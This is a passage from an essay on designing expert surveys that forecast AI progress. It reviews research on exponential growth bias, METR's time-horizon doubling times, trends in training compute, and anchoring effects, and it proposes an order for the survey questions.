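The results on logarithmic graphs are only partly encouraging. In Hutzler and colleagues' experiment, estimates from logarithmic graphs were close to the true value when growth averaged 31% a day, but at 36% or more they were hardly better than estimates from a linear graph with a suitable axis. Growth in these invented epidemics slowed from 100% a day at the start to between 22% and 29% at the end, so the curves bent downwards even on the logarithmic graph. A volunteer who continued the average slope would have guessed too high, so some of the accurate answers may have come from two errors that cancelled out.

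Logarithmic graphs also make single values harder to read. Melnik-Leroy and colleagues tested whether a short lesson could help students in Vilnius read them. Half of the students studied computer science, making them the closest to AI experts of the participants in these experiments. Before the lesson, only 35% of the computer science students who saw the logarithmic graph read a value from it correctly. They then saw two slides explaining that each labelled mark stood for ten times the one before, and a version of the graph with more labels and grid lines. Afterwards, 89% answered correctly. Among students of foreign languages, the share rose only from 50% to 58%.

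Students who saw the linear graph got a different lesson, about comparing outbreaks of different size and timing. When they predicted a value that should have been 640, the computer scientists' average answer rose from 414 to 615 and the language students' from 282 to 406. All the students answered the same questions about the same data twice, and no group went without a lesson, so some of the improvement may come from having a second try.

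Numbers may lead to less bias than either sort of graph. *Exponential-growth prediction bias and compliance with safety measures related to COVID-19* (Banerjee, Bhattacharya and Majumdar, 2021) found that people underestimated growth less when they saw earlier case counts as numbers instead of a graph. This fits Wagenaar and Sagaria's 1975 study, in which β was lower for graphs than for numbers. A questionnaire on AI that shows past time horizons should probably list them in a table, even if it also plots them.

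### Warnings, short steps and feedback

The easiest remedy would be to warn experts about the bias. Lammers and colleagues tested a warning on Americans who were guessing the number of coronavirus cases on each day of the past week. One group first read three sentences explaining that many people wrongly imagine a steady increase and that cases actually doubled every three days. Their guesses followed the true curve more closely than those of a group that read nothing, but the bias did not disappear.

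However, the three sentences contained both a warning and the doubling time, so the experiment can't show which helped. Being aware of the bias did little to help the Swiss students, which suggests that the doubling time mattered more.

In another experiment by Lammers and colleagues, all participants knew the current number of cases and the doubling time of three days, and predicted the number 15 days later. One group estimated only the final number. The other first estimated the number after 3, 6, 9 and 12 days, so each step was one doubling. The second group's final estimates were 173% higher than the first group's.

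These steps turned a problem in compounding into five simple doublings. It is less clear how well short steps work if people don't know the doubling time. In older experiments, Wagenaar and Timmers found no gain from going year by year. In *Exponential Growth Bias in the Prediction of COVID-19 Spread and Economic Expectation*, Banerjee and Majumdar (2020) tested short steps and several other remedies on 700 people in India. Participants learned that a real but unnamed country had 338 cases on day 0, 1,312 on day 5 and 4,661 on day 10, and predicted the number on day 35. The country was the United States, which had 556,676 cases on day 35. Anyone within 5% of that number earned a bonus.

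| Group | Average prediction for day 35 |
|---|---|
| One prediction, straight to day 35 | 33,325 |
| Predictions every 5 days | 118,844 |
| Every 5 days, then the true number and own error in figures | 495,668 |
| Every 5 days, then the true number and own error in a graph | 500,233 |
| Every 5 days, with a range from a statistical model | 480,460 |

Short steps more than tripled the average prediction, but it was still much too low. With feedback, the bias on day 35 was no longer statistically detectable. In the 2023 journal version, feedback and the model's range reduced the bias more than short steps alone did.

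The success of feedback is less impressive than it looks in the table, because the participants with feedback had seen the true number for day 30 before they predicted day 35. They were predicting only 5 days ahead, while the first group was predicting 25 days ahead. Feedback gave them new data as well as a lesson about exponential growth, and the experiment cannot separate their effects.

The true number is also a poor standard for judging whether people compound correctly, because the epidemic slowed down. If the growth of the first ten days had continued, there would have been about 3.3 million cases on day 35. Someone who compounded perfectly and expected no slowdown would have overestimated the true number by a factor of six, a larger error than that of the average participant who took short steps.

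Short steps are easy to use for AI, since an organiser can ask for the time horizon after each successive doubling time instead of once at the end. Feedback takes longer, because an organiser would have to ask experts every few months to predict the next measurement and then show them the result. A one-off survey about the time horizon in 2028 can't give feedback, because the true value isn't known yet. The model's range is the most practical of these remedies, because a computer can produce one at any time. However, it will probably pull the experts' answers towards it, so it helps only if the model is good.

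### Asking investors for prices or returns

In all of these experiments, people predicted a level or a time. Research on the stock market has compared forecasts of levels with forecasts of growth rates, because some surveys ask investors for the future price of a share or index and others ask for the return (the percentage change in price).

*Thinking about Prices versus Thinking about Returns in Financial Markets* (Glaser, Iliewa and Weber, 2016) reports two laboratory studies with 348 students in total and a third study with 212 finance professionals. The professionals forecast the DAX, the main German share index, one month ahead. Half of them completed the sentence "I expect the DAX in 1 month at … points", and the others gave the expected return in percent. The researchers converted the price forecasts into returns.

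Professionals who stated a return were more optimistic by 1.1 percentage points a month, a large difference given that the index rose by an average of 1.5% a month during the study. The professionals had 23 years of experience on average and could use any information they liked. Among the students, who forecast invented assets from charts, the difference was 2.4 percentage points in one study and 1.9 in the other.

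Exponential growth bias cannot explain this result, because a one-month forecast involves no compounding and turning a return into a price takes one multiplication. Glaser and colleagues suggest several other causes, including a dislike of writing negative numbers. Someone who expects a fall can write a slightly lower price, but has to use a minus sign when asked for a return. The students forecast a fall much less often when asked for a return. The difference was smaller among students who did well on a test of resisting intuitive but wrong answers, but it did not depend on their skill with numbers.

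This problem is worse when the question asks for a doubling time, because no doubling time can express a standstill or a decline. An expert who expects either may enter a long doubling time just to fill in the box. The question therefore needs an option such as "it will not double in this period".

*Framing Effects in Stock Market Forecasts* (Glaser, Langer and colleagues, 2005), an earlier study of about 250 German students, found a different pattern. Students who forecast returns were more optimistic than those who forecast prices if the price had been rising, and more pessimistic if it had been falling. The students who forecast returns also gave narrower ranges, although both groups' ranges were too narrow.

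*Forecasting returns instead of prices exacerbates financial bubbles* (Hanaki, Hommes and colleagues, 2023) found something similar in an Amsterdam experiment where the average forecast of six students helped set the next price. Prices were less stable when the students forecast returns rather than prices, apparently because they then extended past trends more strongly.

AI progress has trended upward for years, so the last two studies suggest that experts will forecast faster growth if they have to state a rate. Some of that increase would offset the bias, but experts might also extend the trend more confidently than they have reason to. Higher forecasts from a survey that asks for rates are therefore not necessarily more accurate.

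### Being given a rate and stating one

In the epidemic experiments with growth rates or doubling times, researchers told participants how fast the disease was spreading, so participants only had to extend the growth. Schonger and Sele did this with their students, and Lammers and colleagues did it in their experiment with short steps. When an AI survey asks for a doubling time, experts have to estimate it themselves.

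In AI forecasts too, a spreadsheet should do the compounding. Most students who knew that cases doubled every 3 days still fell short of a million. Organisers can keep this error in extending the growth (the stage 2 error) out of the forecast by calculating the level from a stated doubling time.

The stated rate can still be wrong, because linear thinking can affect how an expert perceives past growth (the stage 1 error). Suppose the time horizon rose from 2.5 hours to 20 hours over the past year, which is three doublings. An expert who thinks in differences remembers a gain of 17.5 hours. At that pace, gaining another 20 hours would take almost 14 months, so the expert reports a doubling time of 14 months instead of 4. Even though the organisers' spreadsheet compounds this rate correctly, the forecast for two years ahead is only about 66 hours, compared with 55 hours from a straight line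 and 1,280 hours from a four-month doubling time.

Experts can also overestimate growth. Glaser and colleagues found signs that some students estimated an average monthly return by dividing the yearly change by 12. This causes little error for shares, because their yearly changes are small. But if a quantity grows eightfold in a year, dividing the 700% increase by 12 gives 58% a month, when the correct rate is 19%. Organisers who compounded 58% over a year would get a factor of about 250 instead of 8. They should therefore ask for a factor per year or a doubling time, and never for a monthly percentage.

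None of these experiments tested whether people state doubling times more accurately than growth rates. Schonger and Sele showed that people make better use of a doubling time than a growth rate when given one, but using a figure is a different skill from estimating it. Still, doubling times have a practical advantage, because an expert can check one against memory by asking how long ago the best time horizon was half of what it is now, which requires no calculation beyond halving.

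Organisers can also check whether an expert misperceives past growth by asking for the doubling time over the past year, which has been measured, as well as the future one. If the measured doubling time was 4 months and the expert answers 14 months to both questions, the forecast probably rests on a misperception. An expert who answers 4 months for the past and 14 for the future expects a slowdown and should be able to give reasons for it.

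### A suggested order of questions

For a forecast of the time horizon, the evidence supports roughly this order, although none of the experiments tested it as a whole:

1. State the current level, its date and how it was measured. Otherwise, experts will start from different levels, and their dates and future levels will differ even if they agree about the growth.
2. Ask how many months the time horizon took to double over the past year. This is the only question with a known answer, so it has to come before the expert sees any measured doubling time.
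3. Ask for the average doubling time over the forecast period, with the reasons for it and an option for "it will not double". This should come before any question about future levels, because an expert who has already written down a low level may choose a doubling time to match it.
4. Ask when the time horizon will reach a stated number of hours, several doublings above the current level. The Swiss students gave their best answers when they had a doubling time in mind and had to name a time.
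5. Ask for the level at the end of the period, without a calculator. The organisers should not use this answer as the forecast, but it can show whether the expert's rate and level agree.
6. Calculate the levels and the date that follow from the answer to question 3, show them to the expert, and let the expert change any of the answers.

The last step matters because a stated doubling time can have implications that the expert has not considered. Someone who answers "4 months" may not believe in a time horizon of 1,280 hours two years from now. The organisers should not assume that the bias alone explains this disbelief, because the expert may know of an obstacle that a single average doubling time does not reflect, such as a shortage of long tasks to train on. In that case, the expert should revise the doubling time and explain why.

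This order is meant to produce good forecasts, so it is a poor way to measure how biased experts are. Someone who has just stated a doubling time will probably use it to work out the level. Organisers who want to measure the bias should ask a random half of the experts for the level first.

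## Using the doubling time of task length as a reference

Experts who state a doubling time from memory have to work it out from the time horizons they remember, and those who think linearly will overestimate it. Organisers can spare experts this step by showing them a measured past doubling time, called a reference doubling time, before they answer.

Remembered time horizons can mislead even an expert who thinks in ratios, because single measurements are noisy and METR sometimes revises them. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 came out 109 days apart in 2025. On METR's original tasks, their time horizons were 138 and 289 minutes, which implies a doubling time of 102 days. On the tasks METR has used since January 2026, they were 214 and 320 minutes, which implies 188 days. An expert who remembered the old figure for GPT-5 and the new one for Opus 4.5 would calculate a doubling time of 90 days. Fitting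 a line to the time horizons of many models averages out much of this noise.

### METR's successive estimates

In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues estimated the doubling time at about 7 months, using models released from 2019 on. Adding models from the following months gave an estimate of 196 days, with a confidence interval of 162 to 223 days.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53. This brought the total from 170 to 228 and the number that take a person at least 8 hours from 14 to 31. METR then measured 14 models again. For models since 2023, the doubling time was 131 days, compared with 165 on the old tasks. The new doubling time is 21% shorter, so the horizon doubles 26% more often, although METR describes this as 20% faster progress.

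In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues updated the trend again. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new tasks include some that would take people far longer than the old ones, and some that are more open-ended. The reported doubling time is about 3.6 months, between the January figures for models since 2023 and models since 2024.

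The table applies each doubling time to a starting level of 20 hours, with METR's confidence intervals in brackets where it gives them:

| Trend | Doubling time | Doublings in two years | Level after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019, original tasks | 196 days (162–223) | 3.7 | about 260 hours |
| Since 2023, original tasks | 165 days (129–211) | 4.4 | about 430 hours |
| Since 2023, Time Horizon 1.1 | 131 days (107–161) | 5.6 | about 960 hours |
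| November 2026 update | about 3.6 months | 6.7 | about 2,000 hours |
| Since 2024, original tasks | 109 days | 6.7 | about 2,100 hours |
| Since 2024, Time Horizon 1.1 | 89 days | 8.2 | about 6,000 hours |

At 40 hours a week, 260 hours is six and a half weeks of work and 6,000 hours is almost three years. The uncertainty is large even within one trend, since a doubling time between 107 and 161 days gives anything from about 460 to 2,300 hours.

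### The start date of the fit

Most of the spread in the table comes from the start date. A line that starts in 2019 gives a lot of weight to years when progress was slower, and a line that starts in 2024 is fitted to few models. Time Horizon 1.1 includes only 11 models that set a record when they came out, and METR gives no interval for its fits since 2024.

Doubling times estimated over short periods can also be inconsistent. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) gave doubling times of about 210 days historically, 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for 2025 up to that point. METR's later estimate for 2024 and 2025 together, using the same original tasks, was 109 days, shorter than either yearly figure. Adding a few models and fitting the line differently was apparently enough to cause the discrepancy.

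For a forecast two years ahead, the trend since 2023 is a reasonable compromise. It covers more time than the forecast does, and it leaves out the years before the first chatbots, when AI developers worked quite differently.

### Errors that grow with the horizon

An error common to all models leaves the doubling time unchanged, but METR's task suite has several errors that distort the estimated doubling time because they affect recent models more than old ones.

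The change of tasks in January 2026, for example, lowered the time horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised that of GPT-5 by 55%, and both shifts made the trend line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. It considers the new suite better, but accepts that it now measures a slightly different quantity.

A few tasks can greatly affect the estimates for models with the longest time horizons. METR (2026), in a note on its modelling assumptions, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a time horizon of 12 hours on all tasks, but only 7 hours 11 minutes without the public ones. Nearly all of the difference comes from a handful of machine learning research tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on these tasks, and METR suspects that the model is simply good at this type of task.

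The human times are also least reliable for the longest tasks. METR has timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of 8 hours or more, and uses estimates for the rest. It reckons that 80% of such estimates are within a factor of 4 of the true time. With data this noisy, the tasks that look longest are often shorter than estimated, which makes the models that solve them look more capable than they are. Correcting for this might lower the horizons of the best models by about 30%, though METR cannot rule out a reduction of anywhere from 0% to 60%. In the other direction, ErnestScribbler found that accounting for people's failed attempts, which METR's human times leave out, raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

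Errors of this size change the doubling time only slightly. A 30% reduction is about half a doubling. If it applied only to the newest model in a two-year trend with a doubling time of 131 days, that model would be 5.1 doublings above the starting point instead of 5.6, and the doubling time would rise to about 144 days. This 10% error is much smaller than the differences between the trends in the table.

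A worse problem is that the old suite has too few hard tasks. None is longer than 30 hours, and METR considers its measurements unreliable above 16 hours. If an agent solves nearly every task, it fails too few to show where its success rate falls to 50%, so the result depends on the shape of the fitted curve. METR last added a model to the old chart in May 2026, so organisers should state that a reference based on that suite describes growth only up to the spring of 2026.

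A different doubt comes from Nguyen and Fithian's estimate that tasks get hardly any harder for AI systems as the time they take humans rises from about 2 to 30 minutes. GPT-4 had a horizon of about 3.5 minutes, so around three of the six and a half doublings from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5 fell in this easy stretch. If those doublings were easier to achieve, later ones should have taken longer, but there is no sign of this so far. From Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Opus 4.5, the horizon rose from 60 to 320 minutes in nine months, or one doubling every 113 days, though this rests on two noisy measurements. Nguyen and Fithian themselves point out that the models' release dates play no part in estimating the horizons, so the straight line on the chart is an observed result rather than an assumption of the method.

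### Success rates of 50% and 80%

A reference based on 50% success can also serve for a question about 80%, because METR's logistic curve links the two horizons:

h80 = h50 · (1/4)^(1/β)

If β, the steepness of the curve, is the same for every agent, the 80% horizon is always the same fraction of the 50% horizon, so both double at the same rate. METR has found very similar trends at the two success rates. It also tested how well different curves predicted results on tasks left out of the fit, and a version with one β for all agents did best.

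The horizon levels, however, are sensitive to the shape of the fitted curve. When METR replaced Opus 4.6's results on all tasks under 15 minutes with perfect scores, the 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over 2 hours, as one would expect of a better agent. But the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because a few failures on easy tasks had forced the curve to be shallow, and without them it could drop more steeply. Other reasonable curves lower the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raise the 80% horizons by up to 100%. Organisers who ask about 80% success should therefore give the current level at 80%, rather than leave experts to derive it from the 50% figure.

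### Other kinds of task

METR found similar exponential trends outside software, although the length of tasks AI can complete differs widely between subjects. A doubling time therefore carries over to other kinds of work better than a task length does, which is another reason to show it to experts.

The doubling time may not carry over completely to other kinds of work. Epoch AI looked for a recent acceleration in AI capabilities and found it on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. In these fields a computer can check the answers, so developers can train models by trial and error. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up in the same way on tasks that are harder to check. For a question about management or legal work, organisers have good reason to show the slower trend since 2019 beside the recent one.

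Time horizons also depend on whether a model may write out its reasoning before answering. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* gives a rough estimate of 15 to 40 minutes for GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, when it has to answer without doing so. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, estimated 30 minutes using only mathematics. The same team had earlier extended the trend from 2019 to April 2026, and its median forecast was that horizons without written reasoning could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. GPT-6 Astra reached that level before the end of 2026. Extending a measured trend can therefore also produce a forecast that is far too low.

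### The dispute over real work

METR's original tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria, while real work is usually messier. Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that charts based on such tasks badly overstate what AI can do in practice and how fast it is improving. In Naam's comparison, the benchmark-based horizons at 80% success are 33 times as long as the horizon from OpenAI's internal data and 41 times as long as the one from Google's.

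For the benchmark side of this comparison, Naam uses horizons reconstructed from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, rather than horizons measured by METR. Any error in the conversion therefore becomes part of the gap. Naam also compares the best benchmark-based horizon on 1 September, 26.7 hours, with each company's internal horizon. This gives larger ratios of 133 for OpenAI and 177 for Google, which imply internal horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes. These ratios are about four times those for matched models, so much of the larger gap comes from comparing different models.

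The companies' own documents support the view that real research is harder for AI than benchmarks. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that agents complete 46% of the delegated research tasks that take a person two to four hours. The figure comes from OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), which is also Naam's source for OpenAI. Success varies with the type of work, and Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that agents fail at 75% of complex coding tasks on inference, the running of finished models. Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, although some parts of the work are becoming automated.

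A success rate of 46% on tasks of two to four hours implies that OpenAI's internal horizon is about two hours at 50% success. The same agents have a horizon of only 12 minutes at 80% success. The 80% horizon is also more sensitive to tasks that nobody could complete, an objection Naam discusses in an addendum. Suppose that one delegated task in ten is impossible. To succeed at 80% of all tasks, an agent must then succeed at 89% of the possible ones. On a curve where the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon, this alone would shorten the measured 80% horizon by a factor of 2.2, but the 50% horizon by only about a quarter. Impossible tasks could therefore explain part of the 33-fold gap, but not all of it.

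OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), published two months earlier, described the company's agents much more favourably. It announced an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This is compatible with a 12-minute horizon if the agents sometimes complete very long, well-defined tasks but fail at more than a fifth of ordinary requests that take longer than 12 minutes.

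For a reference doubling time, whether the gap is growing matters more than its size. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so if real work and benchmarks progress at the same rate, real work lags by 18 months at a doubling time of 3.6 months, or by 22 months at 131 days. The reference is then still correct, and only the starting level has to change. But if horizons on real work doubled only every 7 months while those on benchmarks doubled every 3.6, the gap would grow from a factor of 33 to about 310 in two years, and the reference doubling time would be much too short for real work.

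Naam believes the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success rose much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend. This is weak evidence, since four months is barely more than one doubling time at the benchmark rate. The tasks may also have changed, as OpenAI noted in September that its researchers were giving agents increasingly complex work. If tasks became harder in ways that human working time does not reflect, the horizon would rise more slowly even if the agents were improving as fast as before. A year or two of such data would be far more informative.

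In METR's own results, agents also did worse on messier tasks, and their performance dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests. For the November update, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of them useful, Newsroom America reports. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results show a gap in the level of performance, but none gives a doubling time for work that requires judgment.

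Organisers who want a forecast about real work can still show experts METR's doubling time, but they should not present METR's measured task length as the starting point. They can ask each expert how many times shorter than METR's the task length is for the work in question, and whether that factor will grow or shrink.

### Showing the reference to experts

A reference can do harm through anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to shift toward a number they have already seen. In an experiment that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1974, people watched a wheel of fortune that always stopped at 10 or 65, then estimated the percentage of United Nations members that were African. The median estimate was 25 for those who saw 10 and 45 for those who saw 65, and paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect. Expertise doesn't remove the effect either. In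 a 1987 study by Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale, estate agents toured a house and valued it higher when the researchers had put a higher asking price in the paperwork.

Unlike a number spun on a wheel, a measured doubling time is relevant, so experts who know nothing else should move towards it. But experts may move further than the evidence justifies. For example, an expert with good reasons to expect a doubling time of 3 months might see only the old figure of 7 months and settle on 5. Their forecast of growth over two years would then fall from a factor of 256 to about 28. An outdated reference could therefore distort forecasts as much as exponential growth bias does.

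Showing several trends is safer than showing one, because a single number looks like the right answer. For the time horizon, organisers could list the trends since 2019, since 2023 and from the November update, each with its doubling time and the period and tasks it covers. Experts may still settle on the middle of the list, so organisers should not drop an extreme trend just to keep the list tidy. The list should not include the levels that each trend implies for future dates, because these would anchor experts' answers to the later questions about levels.

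Experts who see the reference before answering cannot misperceive past growth, but their answers will be more alike and it will be hard to tell what each would have said alone. If they answer first, the organisers learn each expert's independent view, but the experts may cling to it after seeing the reference. The psychologists Ilan Yaniv and Eli Kleinberger found in 2000 that people who have already given an estimate tend to give too little weight to advice.

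The order of questions suggested earlier allows for both, if the organisers show experts the measured trends only after they have forecast the doubling time, and then let them revise their forecasts. An expert who said the doubling time over the past year was 14 months, and then sees that it was measured at 4, learns that they were wrong about a fact. That is probably easier to accept than a disagreement about the future. The organisers should keep both the original and the revised forecasts.

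Many experts will have seen METR's chart long before the survey. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* notes that researchers, engineers and businesspeople have reposted it endlessly. Hiding the reference will therefore not eliminate anchoring, and some experts may be anchored to the 7-month doubling time from the first version. The survey could ask them which trends they already know.

Organisers can measure the remaining effect by showing every expert the same trends, with a random half seeing them in a different order. Both halves have the same information, so a clear difference between their forecasts would come from the order alone.

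The caveats should be short enough for experts to read. A note beside the trends could state that they refer to software and research tasks at a 50% success rate, that most of the human times for the longest tasks in the older suite are estimates, and that this suite is unreliable above 16 hours. It should also warn that doubling the horizon does not mean doubling ability. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that no existing measure of AI has a scale on which equal steps are equal improvements. The note should also say that the trends describe the past, since METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that AI is already speeding up AI research at the company.

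## Using the doubling time of computing power as a reference

METR's time horizons go back only to 2019, but researchers have estimated the training compute of AI systems from as early as 1952. More compute has generally led to better systems, so organisers may want to show experts the doubling time of compute as a second reference. Organisers first have to decide which quantity to show, because people use "compute" to mean several things that grow at very different rates.

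### Quantities called compute

In *Trends in AI* (2026, updated in November), Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models, the largest of their time, has grown by a factor of 5 a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4 to 6.

Installed capacity is the combined speed of the world's AI chips, in operations per second. Epoch AI's *AI chip sales* measures it in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same peak speed. In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated that capacity had grown by a factor of 3.3 a year since 2022. *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026), which summarizes that finding, gives a doubling time of seven months, with a 90% interval of 6 to 8 months. The capacity of the chips sold each quarter has grown more slowly, by a factor of 2.5 a year since 2024.

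Epoch AI calculates performance per dollar by dividing the combined speed of the chips sold in a quarter by what buyers spent on them. Performance per dollar rose by 49% a year from 2023 to 2025.

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain from better software, which here includes better training data. If a new method reaches the same capability with a tenth of the operations, effective compute rises tenfold on the same hardware. Anson Ho, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), guesses that software improves by a factor of 10 a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. The last row of the table multiplies his estimate by the factor of 5 for training compute, and its range reflects only the uncertainty about software.

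| Quantity | Period | Factor per year | Doubling time | Factor over two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute, frontier language models | since 2020 | 5 (4–6) | 5.2 months (4.6–6) | 25 |
| Installed capacity | since 2022 | 3.3 (2.7–4.1) | 7 months (6–8) | 11 |
| Capacity sold per quarter | since 2024 | 2.5 | 9 months | 6 |
| Chip performance per dollar | 2023–2025 | 1.49 (1.36–1.66) | 1.7 years (1.4–2.3) | 2.2 |
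| Effective compute | early 2026 | 50 (10–250) | 2.1 months (1.5–3.6) | 2,500 |

Suppose organisers ask how many times more computing power AI will have in two years. An expert who thinks of the largest training run answers 25, one who thinks of installed capacity answers 11, and one who thinks of what a fixed budget buys answers 2. All three have compounded correctly and may agree about everything, but the organisers would probably suspect the third expert of exponential growth bias.

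Even the figure in the right row can mislead. Installed capacity is roughly the sum of past sales, so if sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, capacity will eventually grow at that rate too. The 7-month figure is probably too fast for a forecast made now because it includes 2023, when quarterly sales grew about sixfold. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that compute capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year. Estimates also depend on which chips and years they cover. An older Epoch AI series, which counted only Nvidia chips and started in 2019, gave 2.3-fold growth a year.

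The 5.2-month doubling time for training compute describes the years since 2020 better than it describes the latest models. The largest training run Epoch AI lists, at about 5 × 10^26 operations, is for xAI's Grok 4, a model from July 2025. Ho wrote in February 2026 that capabilities had improved over the past year without much growth in training compute.

Effective compute, which adjusts training compute for software progress, is too uncertain to serve as a reference. Published estimates of software progress in pretraining range from a factor of 1.1 to a factor of 300 per year, partly because researchers know both the training compute and the capability of only a few models. Organisers can show the figure for training compute and ask about software progress separately.

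### The 3.4-month doubling time

OpenAI's *AI and Compute* (May 2018) reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. Compute grew more than 300,000-fold over that period, whereas doubling every two years would have produced a 7-fold increase. OpenAI saw several reasons the trend might continue and thought it would be a mistake to be confident that it would stop in the short term.

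The rapid doubling ended almost immediately. In *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening*, Lyzhov (2021) found that the computing power used in the largest training run doubled less than once between 2018 and 2021, after doubling about ten times in the previous three years. Returning to the trend would have required a training run about 100 times as large as that of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020.

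Later datasets give these doubling times:

| Dataset | Models | Years | Doubling time in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 15 well-known systems | 2012–2018 | 3.4 |
| *Compute Trends* | all | 2012–2017 | 3.7 (2.8–6.2) |
| *Compute Trends* | all | 2017–2022 | 4.5 (3.3–7.1) |
| *Compute Trends* | all | 2012–2022 | 5.7 (4.9–6.7) |
| *Compute Trends* | large-scale only | 2015–2022 | 9.9 (7.7–17.1) |
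| Epoch AI, 2024 | ten largest at any time | 2010–2024 | 5.0 (4.8–5.2) |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | ten largest at any time | after 2018 | 5.8 (5.2–6.5) |

OpenAI's calculation was sound. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* includes an appendix that covers nearly the same years with twice as many systems and finds a doubling time of 3.7 months. The doubling time for the whole decade is longer than for either half because the second half's trend line starts about 20 times lower than the first half's ends. The first line ends with AlphaGo Zero and its relatives, game-playing programs from Google DeepMind that used far more compute than anything else at the time. The researchers prefer to treat such large systems as a separate, slower trend, though they aren't confident in the distinction.

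Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* leaves out two of these programs, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero. Including them would lengthen the doubling time after 2018 from 5.8 to 7 months.

Epoch AI tentatively attributes the slowdown to experiments before 2018 being small compared with the hardware available. Developers could scale up quickly by using more of it, until they needed large clusters built for the purpose. Training compute for language models also grew faster from a low base than at the frontier. It grew by a factor of 9.5 a year from 2017 to 2024 overall, but by only about 5 a year from mid-2020, once language models had caught up with the largest models of other kinds.

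If OpenAI's trend had continued from AlphaGo Zero in October 2017 to GPT-4 in March 2023, the computing power used for training would have doubled 19 times. Epoch AI estimates that it doubled fewer than seven times, so a forecast based on the trend would have been more than 5,000 times too high. A forecaster with a strong exponential growth bias might have come closer, because the bias leads people to underestimate exponential growth.

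A reference based on more models would have predicted GPT-4's training compute better. Before GPT-3, training compute had grown by a factor of 3.2 a year for notable models and 6.9 for the ten largest. Starting from GPT-3's 3 × 10^23 operations, these rates predict between 8 × 10^24 and 7 × 10^25 by the date of GPT-4. That range is wide, a factor of nine, but it contains Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 of 2 × 10^25. Epoch AI made this check afterwards, so it was not a real forecast.

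### From compute to capability

An expert who reads that training compute doubles every 5 months may conclude that AI becomes twice as capable every 5 months. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) make a similar inference from task length in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, where they interpret a 7-month doubling time as AI systems becoming "over three times more capable each year". On the Epoch Capabilities Index, however, the best models have improved linearly since late 2024, gaining 14 points a year. Neither the exponential nor the linear description is more correct than the other.

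Capability can also rise without more training compute. OpenAI's o1 did far better on science and mathematics questions than GPT-4o, its likely predecessor. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* attributes the gain to a new training method rather than to a lot more compute. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5.

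To get from compute to a time horizon, an expert needs some model of how they are related. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, propose one in which the horizon h depends on training compute C and a software multiplier A. If the relation is a power law, it has the form

h = k · (A · C)^γ

where k is a constant. The horizon then doubles γ times for every doubling of effective compute. In their model, software improves through experiments, which also need compute, so its growth rate is proportional to that of the compute spent on them. If the growth rate of all research compute halves, the growth rate of the horizon halves too.

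If a time horizon of 20 hours doubles every 131 days (4.3 months), it reaches about 960 hours in two years. An expert who mistakenly used the doubling time of training compute, 5.2 months, would forecast about 490 hours.

Suppose compute growth slows to one doubling every 10.4 months. If software slows in proportion, as Whitfill and colleagues assume, the horizon doubles every 8.6 months and reaches about 140 hours. If software instead keeps improving tenfold a year, effective compute still grows at 79% of its old rate, so the horizon doubles every 5.4 months and reaches about 430 hours. Two experts who agree about compute can therefore make horizon forecasts that differ by a factor of three because they disagree about software.

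The evidence doesn't settle which of them is right. Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members share the same software. A single slope explained 91% of the variation in the horizon within each family and benchmark, although the curves flattened somewhat at the top. This supports the power law, but it can't show whether software progress slows when compute does. Ho describes a more relevant experiment, in which replacing an older network design with the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 6.3 for runs of 10^15 operations and 26 for runs of 3 × 10^16. If better software helps mainly in larger runs, slower growth in compute would also slow software progress.

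Whitfill and colleagues' model starts from the observation that the horizon and compute both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025. But METR's later estimates show the horizon growing faster since 2023, and Epoch AI reports no matching acceleration in training compute. Either γ has changed, or something besides compute is now driving software progress. Whitfill and colleagues also limit the model to a world in which research labour, human or AI, is not the bottleneck.

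They forecast that if compute growth slows from about 2028, as it does in OpenAI's own spending projections, the horizon at 50% success would reach one month in 2033 instead of 2029.

### Reinforcement learning and the faster trend
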